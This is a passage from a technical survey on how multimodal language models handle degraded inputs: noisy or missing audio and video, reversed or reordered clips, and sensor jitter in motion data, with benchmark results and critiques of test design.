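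The low figure for occlusion is less reassuring because, at severity 70, it is based only on the 17% of versions in which the scene was still recognizable behind the covering patches, while the clean score covers all 273 questions. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the drops for occlusion, darkening, muting and segment removal as lower bounds. Clipping does not have this problem, but the threshold of 0.3 may have been too mild for many clips. If the threshold is a fraction of the loudest value the file can hold, clipping leaves unchanged any recording that stays below 30% of that value.

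Models differ widely in how much they lose under the heaviest visual noise, from 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 15.7 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Higher accuracy on clean inputs offers little protection. The six Gemini models start about 11 points ahead of the other eight, but the two groups lose almost the same amount, 11.6 and 11.3 points. An earlier comparison of 23 video models had a similar result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, ranked Claude 4 Sonnet first overall but 21st on a measure that combines natural noise with unfamiliar kinds of video.

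The four text operations change the wording of the question but leave the answer options intact. If a question loses 70% of its words, it may be unclear whether it is about a cup or a person's mood, however well the model processes sound and images. The 11.3-point drop for missing words is therefore evidence about the effect of garbled instructions, and it should not be used to compare how well models cope with damaged sound and images.

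### Can a damaged stream be worse than no stream?

Kang and colleagues also replaced the frames with blank ones, or the whole soundtrack with silence, and compared the results with those for damaged inputs. They report that accuracy was on average 1.9 points lower with damaged vision than with blank frames, and 2.7 points lower with damaged sound than with silence. Accuracy was lower in both comparisons for all 14 models. With damaged text, however, accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with no text.

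The finding for sound agrees with the scores for single operations. Twelve of the 14 models are less accurate when 70% of the soundtrack is muted than when all of it is, even though the filter had removed the most thoroughly muted clips. The remaining fragments of speech or stray sounds may suggest wrong answers.

The finding for vision is much harder to confirm. The paper does not identify the damaged condition used in the comparison, and nine of the 14 models score higher with the heaviest visual noise than with blank frames. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the reported difference implies an accuracy of 55.4% with damaged vision, but its lowest published score is 70.3% with only the picture damaged and 63.0% with several inputs damaged at once. Until the condition is known, the 1.9 points are weak evidence that noisy pictures reduce accuracy more than missing ones do.

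Silence can affect answers too, since it still reaches the model as vectors. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, measured its effect on questions that a model can answer from text alone. They added five seconds of silence, Gaussian noise or an everyday sound such as rain. They set the noise level relative to the loudest value a file can hold, because there was no signal to compare it to. The level was mostly −40 decibels, or 1% of the maximum amplitude.

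On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, but adding silence changed 10.2% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in equal numbers. On science questions, Phi-4-multimodal's score fell from 78.8% without audio to 76.3% with silence and 74.4% with noise. Li and colleagues ran both models with settings that avoid random variation between runs, so the audio caused the changes. When they instead took a majority vote over eight answers, the share of changed answers for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fell to 4.3%. Many of the affected answers were probably borderline, and any small change to the input could have changed them.

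A score with silence or blank frames is thus not a neutral baseline. To measure the value of a stream in SCEVAL, a tester would also need to run the model with no audio or image input at all.

### What happens when several streams are damaged together?

Damaging both streams may lower accuracy by more or less than the sum of the separate drops, depending on whether the questions need one stream or both. If either the sight or the sound of a barking dog is enough to answer a question, the question becomes unanswerable only when both streams are damaged, so the joint drop exceeds the sum. If a question requires both streams, damage to either one makes it unanswerable. Adding the separate drops then counts the same lost question twice, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum.

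Maharana and colleagues found the first pattern. They built 15 pairs of matching damage, such as rain in the picture with the sound of rain, at five severities. Their subjects were recognition models, not language models. At the highest severity, CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound changed as follows:

- Picture damaged: a drop of 9.5 points.
- Sound damaged: a drop of 15.0 points.
- Both damaged: a drop of 29.9 points, against a sum of 24.5.

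On Kinetics-Sounds, another collection of action clips, the separate drops were 12.6 and 7.1 points and the joint drop was 30.0. Rain affects the camera and the microphone together, so tests that damage one stream at a time would have badly underestimated its effect on this model. Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of damage. On VGGSound, CAV-MAE keeps 54.9% accuracy when the frames are rotated and parts of the sound are silent, but only 17.3% under heavy compression, which people can easily see and hear through.

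Kang and colleagues report the second pattern for language models. They tested 29 combinations of damage on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5. For every model and every combination of text, vision and sound, the average drop from damaging the inputs together was smaller than the sum of the drops from damaging each one separately, although five of the 16 differences were not statistically significant. This fits how annotators chose the questions, since they looked for ones in which at least two inputs contribute evidence.

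However, double counting cannot explain all of this. Damaging a second stream may add few new errors, but it should not normally correct existing ones. Gemini 3 Flash loses 13.6 points when 70% of the question's words are missing and 13.2 points under the heaviest visual noise, but only 9.5 points when both are applied. It loses only 3.4 points when the heaviest visual noise is combined with muting half the sound. With all three kinds of damage applied at these levels, it scores 81.7%, slightly above its clean score.

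Kang and colleagues attribute such gains to the filter, which discards uninterpretable soundtracks and so leaves easier examples. That could explain much of the improvement when sound is involved. The explanation is less convincing when dropped words are combined with visual noise, because annotators discarded hardly any noisy pictures. Chance also affects the results, since a score near 70% on 273 questions has a margin of error of about five points. A fair test of joint damage would compare clean, singly damaged and jointly damaged versions of the same questions.

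Dropping more words from the question lowers accuracy when nothing else is damaged. Under the heaviest visual noise, however, all 14 models do worse when 30% of the words are missing than when 70% are, by between 0.5 and 3.6 points. The severity of damage to one input therefore does not predict its effect once another input is damaged too. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may treat the picture differently once the text is obviously broken, but they do not claim to have found the cause.

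### Do models become less confident when the evidence is poor?

Users can work around a model's failures on noisy recordings if its answers indicate how uncertain they are. SCEVAL requires a confidence level of low, medium or high with each answer. Its prompt also includes a warning that the question, picture or sound may be degraded.

Despite this warning, the share of wrong answers that were given with high confidence rose from 17.1% on clean inputs to 31.5% under the most harmful combination of damage to text, vision and sound, averaged over the four models in the joint tests. Wrong answers also became more common, so the effect on users is larger than this increase alone. The published figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply that about 1.8% of all its answers were both wrong and highly confident on clean questions, compared with about 7.3% under the combined damage.

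The prompt contributes to the problem because it states that exactly one option is correct and gives the model no way to decline. A stated confidence level is a crude measure of what a model would do in an open conversation. But an option to decline does not solve the problem by itself. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models that option and replaced streams instead of adding noise. The models' confidence stayed between roughly 60% and 100% even when all three inputs were wrong.

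## What does playing video or audio backwards test?

Noise makes evidence harder to recognize. Temporal reversal leaves every frame of a video as clear as it was and changes only the sequence:

(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) → (x_T, …, x₂, x₁)

A reversed clip shows the same people, objects and places for the same length of time, so a model that ignores the order of the frames gets the same information from both versions. Reversal changes the order of events and therefore what appears to cause what. If a ball breaks a window in the original, the reversed clip shows the window repairing itself as the ball flies out of it.

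Testers also shuffle frames into a random order, which destroys the smooth motion between neighbouring frames and makes the clip look broken. Reversal preserves that motion, so a reversed clip can look like an ordinary recording of a different event.

### A door, a pot and a sentence

Reversing a video of someone opening a door produces a video of someone closing it. The new event is as plausible as the old one, and the correct answer to "Does the door open or close?" changes.

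Reversing a video of someone stirring a pot changes very little, because the spoon just circles the other way, so people struggle to tell which way such clips are playing. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips both forwards and backwards. They judged the direction correctly 61.1% of the time for cyclic movements, compared with 81% to 85% for movements such as falling, exploding or cutting.

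A spoken sentence played backwards is unintelligible. Its mel-spectrogram is essentially the original with its columns in reverse order, so the energy in each short window is preserved, but many speech sounds depend on how the energy changes from one window to the next. A "t", for example, is a brief silence followed by a burst of noise, and reversal puts the burst first. Because reversal destroys the words as well as their order, a wrong answer to "What did the speaker say?" doesn't show whether the model follows order.

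Testers can isolate the effect of order by cutting the recording at its pauses and rearranging the pieces, each still playing forwards. Audio models represent the order of sounds. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted the internal representation of when a sound occurred. In three models, this flipped 71% to 84% of the before-or-after answers that had disagreed with the shift.

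### Reversing one stream or all of them

If a tester reverses only the video of the opening door, the door closes on screen while the soundtrack still starts with the latch clicking and ends with the hinges creaking. This creates a cross-modal mismatch, which reversing both streams together would not.

With the uniform probabilities assumed earlier, RAVEN's Algorithm 1 would reverse only the audio or only the video in 14 of 64 examples, and both in one. The algorithm never reverses motion data, so a reversed video in AVS-QA always conflicts with the sensor readings.

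Reversing motion data correctly means reversing the order of the accelerometer and gyroscope values and also changing the sign of the gyroscope values. When a movement runs backwards, its acceleration keeps its sign, but its velocity changes sign, including the angular velocity that a gyroscope measures. If the gyroscope values keep their original sign, the recorded rotation contradicts the changing direction of gravity in the accelerometer data.

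Most of the experiments below use silent video, so they test whether a model follows order within one stream, not how it handles a conflict between streams.

### How sampling can hide the order

A model usually receives only a sample of a clip's frames, and the sample may not show the order of events. Suppose a spoon circles the pot once a second and the software takes two frames a second. The frames then alternate between two opposite positions of the spoon, and the sequence looks the same in both directions. In a two-minute clip reduced to eight frames, a door that opens and shuts within a few seconds may not appear to move at all. Kang and colleagues report a 2.8-point drop for SCEVAL's temporal-order probes, but the drop is hard to interpret because their models received at most eight frames per clip.

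The encoder can lose order too. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames with nearly identical filters, which amounts to averaging them. Encoders differ widely in how sensitive they are to frame order. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the vectors for forward and reversed clips, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. It is about 0.85 for VideoPrism but only 0.37 to 0.41 for V-JEPA 2.

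Seeing more frames does not necessarily help a model tell whether a video is playing backwards. Matta and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on three-second clips, and its accuracy was 57.3% at two frames per second and 60.6% at 30, which included every frame in the clip.

### Do models notice that a clip runs backwards?

For their REVEAL benchmark, Sethuraman and colleagues assembled 1,300 pairs of forward and reversed clips, each 5 to 15 seconds long. The clips show processes with a clear direction, such as pouring or melting, and have no sound that could give the direction away. Models had to describe each clip and report anything unusual. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano both reported nothing unusual in a reversed video of water being poured into a cup.

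REVEAL's detection scores cover other anomalies as well as reversal. Each model describes a clip, says whether it contains anomalies, and then answers a targeted question. For temporal anomalies, that question usually lists reverse motion, shuffled frames and abrupt cuts as possibilities. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers and gives credit for partial detection. A separate multiple-choice test rearranges the steps of cooking videos and has models identify which came first, which came last, or the whole order.

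| | Spatial anomalies (%) | Temporal anomalies (%) | Rearranged cooking steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.0 | 97.0 | 94.9 |
| Chance | not defined | not defined | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.3 | 30.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.8 | 9.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.2 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3 | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 32.5 | 3.7 | 17.2 |

The detection task has no chance level because answers are free-form. Its temporal score pools reversal with shuffled frames, cuts and mixed scenes, so 30.6% is not Gemini's accuracy on reversed clips. Still, the larger Qwen model is far better than the smaller one at noticing spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects and colour shifts, but no better at noticing temporal ones.

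Tests that ask directly about playback direction have a chance level of 50%. Matta and colleagues removed cyclic movements and clips that people found ambiguous, which left 212 clips, each shown in both directions. People judged 89.2% of these correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.1%, and GPT-5 scored 56.1%. GPT-4o classified 87% of the clips as forward. People have a milder bias towards forward playback. On the original 360 clips, they misjudged 39% of the reversed versions but only 9% of the forward ones.

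Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found that nearly all the open models they tested gave the same answer for every clip. Many of these models did better when they had to choose between two captions, one for each direction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly for 66.6% of clips, against 50% by chance. The caption task is easier in that a model needs only the order of the frames to choose between "opens the door" and "closes the door", whereas recognizing reversed playback also requires knowing which order is natural.

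This distinction may also reconcile two findings about what happens inside models. Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict playback direction from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy was 73.1% at the encoder, 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model, and 51.4% at the eighteenth. They conclude that the language model's expectations about events override the evidence. The encoder figure is not directly comparable with the others, because that classifier received the vectors for the whole clip in order, but the two language-model figures were measured the same way.

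By contrast, Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that information about the order of frames becomes easier to read in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. Rahman studied a different model and also asked a different question. A model can track which frame came first without representing whether the event runs in its natural direction.

### TemRobBench: events in the wrong order

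In *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rearranged whole events instead of reversing frames. Their benchmark, TemRobBench, has 1,686 questions about 562 instructional videos, with an average of 6.4 events each. Each event still plays forwards, but the order of events changes, so an electrician may arrange the separated wires before stripping off the insulation.

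The model must choose the order of events shown in the video from four options. One is correct, one gives the original order, and the other two are wrong in other ways. Choosing the original order suggests that the model relied on what usually happens. A second test leaves the video intact but adds to the question a list of its events in a misleading order.

The 16 models scored between 24.0% and 67.1% on the unedited videos, and between 16.8% and 31.2% after the events were rearranged, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o fell from the highest score, 67.1%, to the lowest, 16.8%. In 82.3% of the cases it had originally answered correctly, it switched to the option with the original order. The misleading text lowered GPT-4o's score less, from 83.6% to 57.9%.

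Liang and colleagues then asked each question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and counted a question as passed only if the model answered correctly at least three times. A model that guesses independently each time would pass 5.1% of the questions, and one that always picks the same letter would pass none. On the rearranged videos, six of the 16 models passed fewer than 5%, and the best passed 25.0%.

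TemRobBench also shows why a small accuracy drop is poor evidence of robustness. The 7-billion-parameter version of VILA1.5 lost only 3.2 points on the rearranged videos, the smallest loss of all 16 models, but its accuracy on the original videos was 24.0%, already below chance.

### What does a small drop mean?

A model may keep its accuracy on reversed clips because the question doesn't depend on order or because the model ignores order. Suppose a tester plays a clip of a white door opening, then plays it backwards. Each table cell gives the answer for the forward clip, then the answer for the reversed one.

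| Question | Model that follows order | Model that ignores order |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the door? | white, white | white, white |
| Does the door open or close? | opens, closes | opens, opens |

If the tester keeps "opens" as the reference answer after reversing the clip, only the model that follows the order of events loses accuracy, so treating a small drop as a good result would reward a model for missing the reversal.

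Benchmarks score such drops in opposite ways. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, by Wang and colleagues, treats a small drop after removing or shuffling frames as robustness. It ranks the Gemini 1.5 models highest, with no drop, and the Claude models poorly, but suggests that Claude may depend more on precise timing. *INFACT* (2026) counts changed answers as a good sign, but only on order-dependent questions that the model first answered correctly. Several open models score zero on this measure, while Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.337 and Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.719.

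Many benchmark questions can be answered without knowing the order of the frames. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. Rahman found that the effect varies with the type of question. Shuffling lowered the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy by 37 points on questions about how an object changes, but by only one point on questions about speed. Giving the models a single frame lowered their accuracy on the speed questions by 11 points, so evidence that a question requires several frames does not establish that their order matters.

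In other cases, the model seems to be at fault. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling a video's frames hardly affects how well general-purpose models recognize emotions but makes specialized classifiers perform far worse. The frame order evidently contains useful information that the general-purpose models don't use, although the specialized classifiers could also be doing worse partly because shuffled faces look unnatural.

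### Paired forward and backward questions

Testers can separate the two explanations by giving each direction its own reference answer. The answer to "Does the door open or close?" is then "opens" for one clip and "closes" for the other, and a model must get both right to pass. A model that ignores order gives the same answer twice and always fails, even though half its answers are correct. Random guessing passes a quarter of the pairs. The colour question has the same answer in both directions, so testers can exclude it from the measure of order.

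Rahman used 95 reversed clips that have their own reference answers. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79% of the questions correctly on the original clips and 56% on the reversed ones. When it was wrong about a reversed clip, it gave the answer for the forward version 75% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random errors. The model therefore follows the order of events to some extent, but also tends to describe them in their usual direction.

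A model can also keep its accuracy on reversed video by taking the frame order from position codes. It receives these codes with the frames, and they mark where each frame belongs. In a second experiment, Rahman reversed the frames but left the position codes in their original order. Questions about the direction of movement had four options, so chance was 25%. When frames and codes both ran backwards, Molmo2-8B gave the correct reversed answer for 60% of clips. With the original codes, this fell to 8%, and the model gave the forward answer for 67%. Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the reversed answer for 65%, so it followed the frames. A tester who reverses frames inside the software, rather than in the video file, could therefore wrongly conclude that Molmo2 ignores order, when it is taking the order from the codes.

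### Can training make models follow order?

Liang and colleagues address the failures seen on TemRobBench with PanoDPO, which extends a method that trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. PanoDPO adds two comparisons, which train the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability with the intact video than with a damaged one, and to keep that probability high when the question contains misleading text.

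The method raised the share of questions that LLaVA-OV-7B passed on rearranged videos from 8.8% to 16.6%. Instructing the model to focus on the video had almost no effect (8.9%). Shuffling frames to create the damaged video worked better than cropping or blanking them. After training, the model still switched to the usual order in 55.5% of the cases it had originally answered correctly, down from 72.2%.

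Xue and colleagues' method, ArrowRL, rewards a model for matching the reference answer and for answering differently when the video runs backwards:

reward = similarity to reference + α × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed video)

A fixed α would train the model wrongly on clips like the stirring one, where the same description fits both directions. ArrowRL therefore sets α to zero when the answer for the reversed video already resembles the reference. On one set of forward-or-backward questions, training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 51.6% to 72.6%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 51.6% to 54.8%.

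A more basic approach is to remove the shortcuts from the training data. In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated clips in pairs, such as an object speeding up and the same movement reversed, so that it slows down. The same sets of frames appear equally often under both labels. They prove that a model without access to the frames' order cannot then do better than always choosing the more common label, which gives 50% accuracy when the two are balanced.

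They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 synthetic clips, most of them built on this principle. Its accuracy on new synthetic clips rose from 48.8% to 81.3%, but only to 52.0% when they shuffled the training frames. On four benchmarks of motion in video, mean accuracy rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points across three models, and the gains disappeared when the test frames were shuffled or reversed. A large drop under reversal is desirable here because it shows that the improvement came from following frame order.

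## What does sensor jitter simulate, and what does it leave out?

Sensor jitter adds a small random error to each reading but, unlike temporal reversal, keeps the readings in order. The error can be in a reading's value or its timing, and tests of multimodal models usually change the value. Biswas and colleagues say the Gaussian noise in RAVEN's motion data simulates faulty or low-resolution sensors. The robustness test for *QA-MoE* (2026), a model that recognizes sentiment from text, sound and video, also uses Gaussian noise to represent sensor jitter. It adds the noise to the audio encoder's output, not to the recording.

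### Errors in values and errors in time

If x(t) is the true signal and t_k is the intended time of reading k, the two kinds of jitter are:

- Value jitter: y_k = x(t_k) + n_k, where n_k is a random error in the value.
- Timing jitter: y_k = x(t_k + δ_k), where δ_k is a random error in time.

When a sensor lies still on a table, value jitter makes its readings fluctuate, but timing jitter doesn't change them, because a constant signal has the same value a few milliseconds earlier or later.

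A timing error on a moving sensor causes a larger error in the reading when the signal changes faster. Suppose a wrist shakes back and forth twice a second, and its acceleration follows a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The timing errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds.

- Acceleration in g: x(t) = sin(2π × 2t)
- Root-mean-square (RMS) rate of change: 2π × 2 × 1/√2 = 8.9 g per second
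- RMS error: 8.9 × 0.005 = 0.044 g

This error is about 6% of the signal's RMS value of 0.71 g. At eight shakes a second, it would be four times as large. The error is greatest when the acceleration passes through zero and almost disappears at the peaks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.044 g has the same overall size but disturbs peaks, zero crossings and pauses alike, so a test with value noise is weak evidence of how a model handles timing errors.

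Software can correct uneven sampling if it has the true recording times. In *Data Augmentation of Wearable Sensor Data for Parkinson's Disease Monitoring* (2017), Um, Pfister and colleagues collected wristband data at 62.5 readings a second and resampled them to 120 because the sampling was irregular. But timestamps can be wrong. Stisen and colleagues introduced the HHAR dataset in 2015 to study differences between devices, using several models of phone and watch with different sampling rates. According to *HeteroWear* (2026), a paper on recognizing activities across different wearables, HHAR's timestamps contain isolated jumps of several years, which look like a hardware clock fault. RAVEN's motion encoder was trained partly on HHAR, so its training data included some variation between devices, but Biswas and colleagues don't measure how such variation affects RAVEN's answers.

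The size of value jitter also has to be set relative to some measure of the data. RAVEN bases its noise on the "empirical variance" of the sensor data but doesn't specify whether this is the variance of one recording or of the whole dataset. If it is the variance of one recording, a recording of someone sitting still gets almost no noise and a recording of someone running gets a lot, whereas a real sensor has electronic noise even at rest. If it is the variance of the dataset, every recording gets equally strong noise, which could hide a small hand movement but barely affect a run. QA-MoE takes the second approach and scales its noise by a standard deviation from the training set.

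### A simple error model for an IMU

Real sensors also make errors that don't average out. For one axis of an accelerometer or gyroscope, a simple model is

y_k = (1 + s) x_k + b_k + n_k, with b_{k+1} = b_k + w_k

Here x_k is the true value and y_k the recorded one.

**Scale error (s)** stretches or shrinks every reading by the same proportion. With s = 0.02, an accelerometer at rest reads about 10.0 instead of 9.8 metres per second squared. Whether this matters depends on the question. In *BEDTime* (2025), a benchmark in which language models describe time series, multiplying a series by a constant helped most models. Scaling preserves the general shape of a curve, but Um and colleagues point out that it can change the correct label when activities differ in intensity. The same would apply to a question about whether a cup landed gently.

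**Bias (b_k)** is an offset that the sensor adds to every reading. It drifts slowly because each step adds a small random change, w_k, to the previous bias. A constant gyroscope bias of 0.01 radians per second causes an orientation error of 8.6 degrees after 15 seconds. Random noise of the same size, at 200 readings a second, typically causes an error of only 0.16 degrees because most of it cancels out.

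**Random noise (n_k)** is an error drawn independently for each reading. Gaussian value jitter simulates this term and leaves s and b at zero.

*Galilean Robots, Aristotelian Sensors* (2026), a paper on calibrating robot sensors, simulates bias as a random walk, as above, and bases its noise values on EuRoC, a dataset of drone flights. At 200 readings a second, these values give accelerometer noise of 0.028 metres per second squared in each reading. The bias typically changes by only 0.012 in 15 seconds, but by 0.073 in ten minutes. A short clip can therefore look noisy but stable, even though the sensor drifts noticeably over a long recording.

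The sensor's axes can also be slightly misaligned. *NeuRIO* (2026), a system that estimates how robots move relative to one another, simulates this by rotating each device's readings by a fixed random angle with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 degrees. A rotation of 1.5 degrees can add 0.26 metres per second squared of gravity to an axis that should be horizontal. That is more than twice the random accelerometer noise in the same simulation (0.1). Unlike that noise, it has the same sign in every reading while the device stays in the same position.

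### Faults that random noise misses

Gaussian noise is a reasonable model for some disturbances. *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors* (2026) uses it to simulate electronic and thermal noise, rounding, and soft tissue that shifts under the sensor. The paper simulates spikes, packet errors and brief loss of skin contact with salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces scattered readings with extreme values.

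Even this is too simple for many dropouts, because wireless sensors send readings in packets, and each lost packet removes a run of consecutive readings. At 200 readings a second, a 0.2-second gap removes 40 readings, enough to lose the whole impact of a cup on a counter. If the software then joins the remaining readings together, the gap also makes every later reading 0.2 seconds early. The language models in BEDTime cope fairly well when up to 25% of a series is missing but do much worse from 50%. That result may not apply to questions about brief events, where even a small gap can remove all of the evidence.

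Training on incomplete recordings can make a model less sensitive to gaps in sensor data. *LSM-2* (2025), a wearable health model that does not use language, was trained this way and did better than its predecessor in 11 of 12 tests that removed sensors or stretches of time.

Saturation, the motion sensor's equivalent of clipped sound, affects the strongest movements. An accelerometer with a range of ±4 g records impacts of 5 g and 9 g as 4 g, so the height of the peak doesn't show which impact was harder. *MoE-Gyro* (2025) handles reconstructing such readings separately from removing noise, with a dedicated network trained on iPhone recordings with known peaks.

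Adding noise to the sensor values cannot reproduce the mismatch caused by clock drift. A clock that gains four seconds in four hours gains only about four milliseconds in 15 seconds, so drift barely changes a short stretch of motion data. By the end of a four-hour recording, however, the software will match the motion data with video from four seconds away.

A device worn at a different angle can have much larger effects, because gravity then acts along a different axis of the sensor. *SetCon*, the model for motion data and language discussed earlier, estimates how a device sits on the body from a few unlabelled recordings and passes this estimate to the encoder. Without the estimate, its mean accuracy across 13 real datasets fell from 55.9% to 41.5%. It also labelled 86% of sitting, standing and lying recordings as lying in a version of the test with more detailed activity descriptions.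 The method assumes that a device stays in place while someone wears it, so the results don't cover a loose watch that turns halfway through a recording.

Um and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of which variations matter in everyday recordings. They trained a neural network to distinguish two states of Parkinson's disease, bradykinesia (slowed movement) and dyskinesia (involuntary movement), using data from wristbands that 25 patients wore in daily life. They altered copies of the training data in various ways and tested the network on recordings from patients it had not seen.

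| Change to the training data | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.54 |
| Value jitter | 77.52 |
| Scaling | 79.46 |
| Time-warping (stretching and compressing parts of the recording) | 82.00 |
| Rotation | 82.62 |
| Rotation, time-warping and reordered segments | 86.88 |

Jitter did not help, while rotation, which imitates different sensor positions, helped more than any other single change. Um and colleagues think jitter failed because its rapid fluctuations resemble dyskinesia, so adding it would make a slow, steady recording look dyskinetic. The test recordings had no added noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with jitter protects against noise. It suggests that differences in how people wore the device were a bigger obstacle for this network than random noise.

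### Why averages hide jitter in AVS-QA

The questions in AVS-QA, as noted earlier, come partly from statistics of 15-second windows of motion data, such as the mean, RMS and skewness. At 200 readings a second, each window has 3,000 readings. Averaging them shrinks independent zero-mean noise by a factor of √3,000, or about 55:

typical shift of the mean = σ/√3,000 ≈ σ/55

Bias, scale error and rotation don't shrink this way. The next table compares plausible error sizes for an accelerometer at rest, in metres per second squared.

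| Error | Effect on one reading | Effect on the 15-second mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.1 | typically 0.1 | typically 0.002 |
| Constant bias of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scale error of 2%, vertical axis | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rotation of 1.5 degrees, horizontal axis | up to 0.26 | up to 0.26 |

Even slow drift can shift the mean more than noise does. With the values from *Galilean Robots, Aristotelian Sensors*, drift within the window typically shifts the mean 13 times as much as noise, although the noise in a single reading is larger than the change in bias over the whole window.

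Noise changes other statistics more than the mean. Suppose 3,000 readings from a gyroscope axis have a mean of 0.2 radians per second, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a skewness of 1, and a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean typically shifts by 0.009. RMS rises from 0.54 to 0.73 because noise adds to the average squared value, and skewness falls from 1 to about 0.35 because symmetrical noise makes the distribution more symmetrical. The extremes are even more sensitive. When a sensor is at rest, the largest of 3,000 noisy readings typically lies about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise above the true value.

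These differences matter because the question writer may have seen more than the three named statistics. RAVEN's paper attributes its statistical extractor to *LLaSA* (Imran, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier model that answers questions about motion data. LLaSA's features include moving averages, the minimum, maximum, median and variance, and measures of repeating movement. Noise can change a maximum or a variance considerably but hardly changes a median.

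Jitter therefore probably leaves the evidence for some AVS-QA questions almost intact, especially if they depend on average motion. This is an inference from how the dataset was made, and Biswas and colleagues do not test it. RAVEN answers from the noisy readings rather than the statistics, and its encoder might average the noise away or encode it as movement. Other questions may depend on a brief event. In one of the paper's examples, a sudden spike in the motion data suggests that someone washing their hands is reaching for soap. The mean of a 15-second window reveals little about such a spike, and strong noise could hide it.

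### What does motion data add to RAVEN?

On AVS-QA, RAVEN's average score is 0.56 with video alone, 0.67 with video and sound, and 0.78 with motion data as well. Adding motion data to video and sound is a relative gain of 16.4%, with accuracy rising from 0.61 to 0.73, coherence from 0.69 to 0.82, and completeness from 0.71 to 0.78.

RAVEN therefore seems to get useful information from the sensor, at least for questions written with access to its readings. But the paper does not make clear whether the version without motion data was trained that way or had the data removed after training. In the second case, part of the 0.11-point gain could be a penalty for missing input, like the one Sui and colleagues found in classifiers of text and images.

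The gain also does not show whether noisy motion data are useful. RAVEN's drop from 0.78 to 0.75 under mismatch combines the effects of jitter and all the other perturbations. With the uniform draws assumed earlier, Algorithm 1 would add jitter to one example in six. Even if jitter eliminated the sensor's contribution in those examples, the average would fall by 0.11/6 = 0.018. The published drop is compatible with that outcome and with jitter having no effect.

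A test of jitter alone would keep the sound and video clean and compare RAVEN's scores with clean motion data, jittered motion data and none. The jittered readings would still be useful if RAVEN scored higher with them than with no motion data, and misleading if it scored lower.

### How much evidence is there for language models that use motion data?

Direct evidence on jitter is very thin, because research on other language models for motion data has mostly examined different problems.

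*SetCon* shows that such a model can depend strongly on its sensor. A language model built on its encoder identified activities with a mean accuracy of 59.2%. Without any motion data, accuracy on a subset of the same recordings was 5.6%. When given the motion data from another recording, the model named the other recording's activity in 59% of cases. The model was clearly using the signal and not just guessing from the question, but these tests removed or replaced the signal completely, so they are little evidence of how it would handle a slightly noisy one. The training data for SetCon's encoder included white noise and a constant bias in each window.

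*IMU4D* (2026), which reconstructs movements and describes them in text, varies where people wear the sensors. Its results changed little when the wrist, thigh or ear sensor moved to the other side of the body, but were clearly worse with only one sensor. Most deployments will have just one or two devices, so the number of sensors may matter more than which side they are worn on.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SensingAgents* that their system is robust to corrupted signals, but their experiments don't include any. The system has several language-model agents analyse sensors on different parts of the body and debate any disagreement. It reached 79.5% accuracy on recordings of seven everyday activities without training on them, but 60.7% when its signal-processing tools were removed. These tools calculate averages and repeating patterns, which may remove some random noise before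 the language model receives the results. They could still fail on a rotated phone, because the step detector uses peaks along an axis that is assumed to be vertical. Zheng and colleagues partly blame device orientation for the system's frequent confusion of sitting and standing, and list arbitrary orientations and missing sensors as open problems.

Giving a language model sensor values as text may create another weakness. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) argues that splitting a number such as 0.2801 into tokens may destroy information about its size. If so, a tiny error that changes the digits could affect an answer disproportionately, but this would need a separate test.

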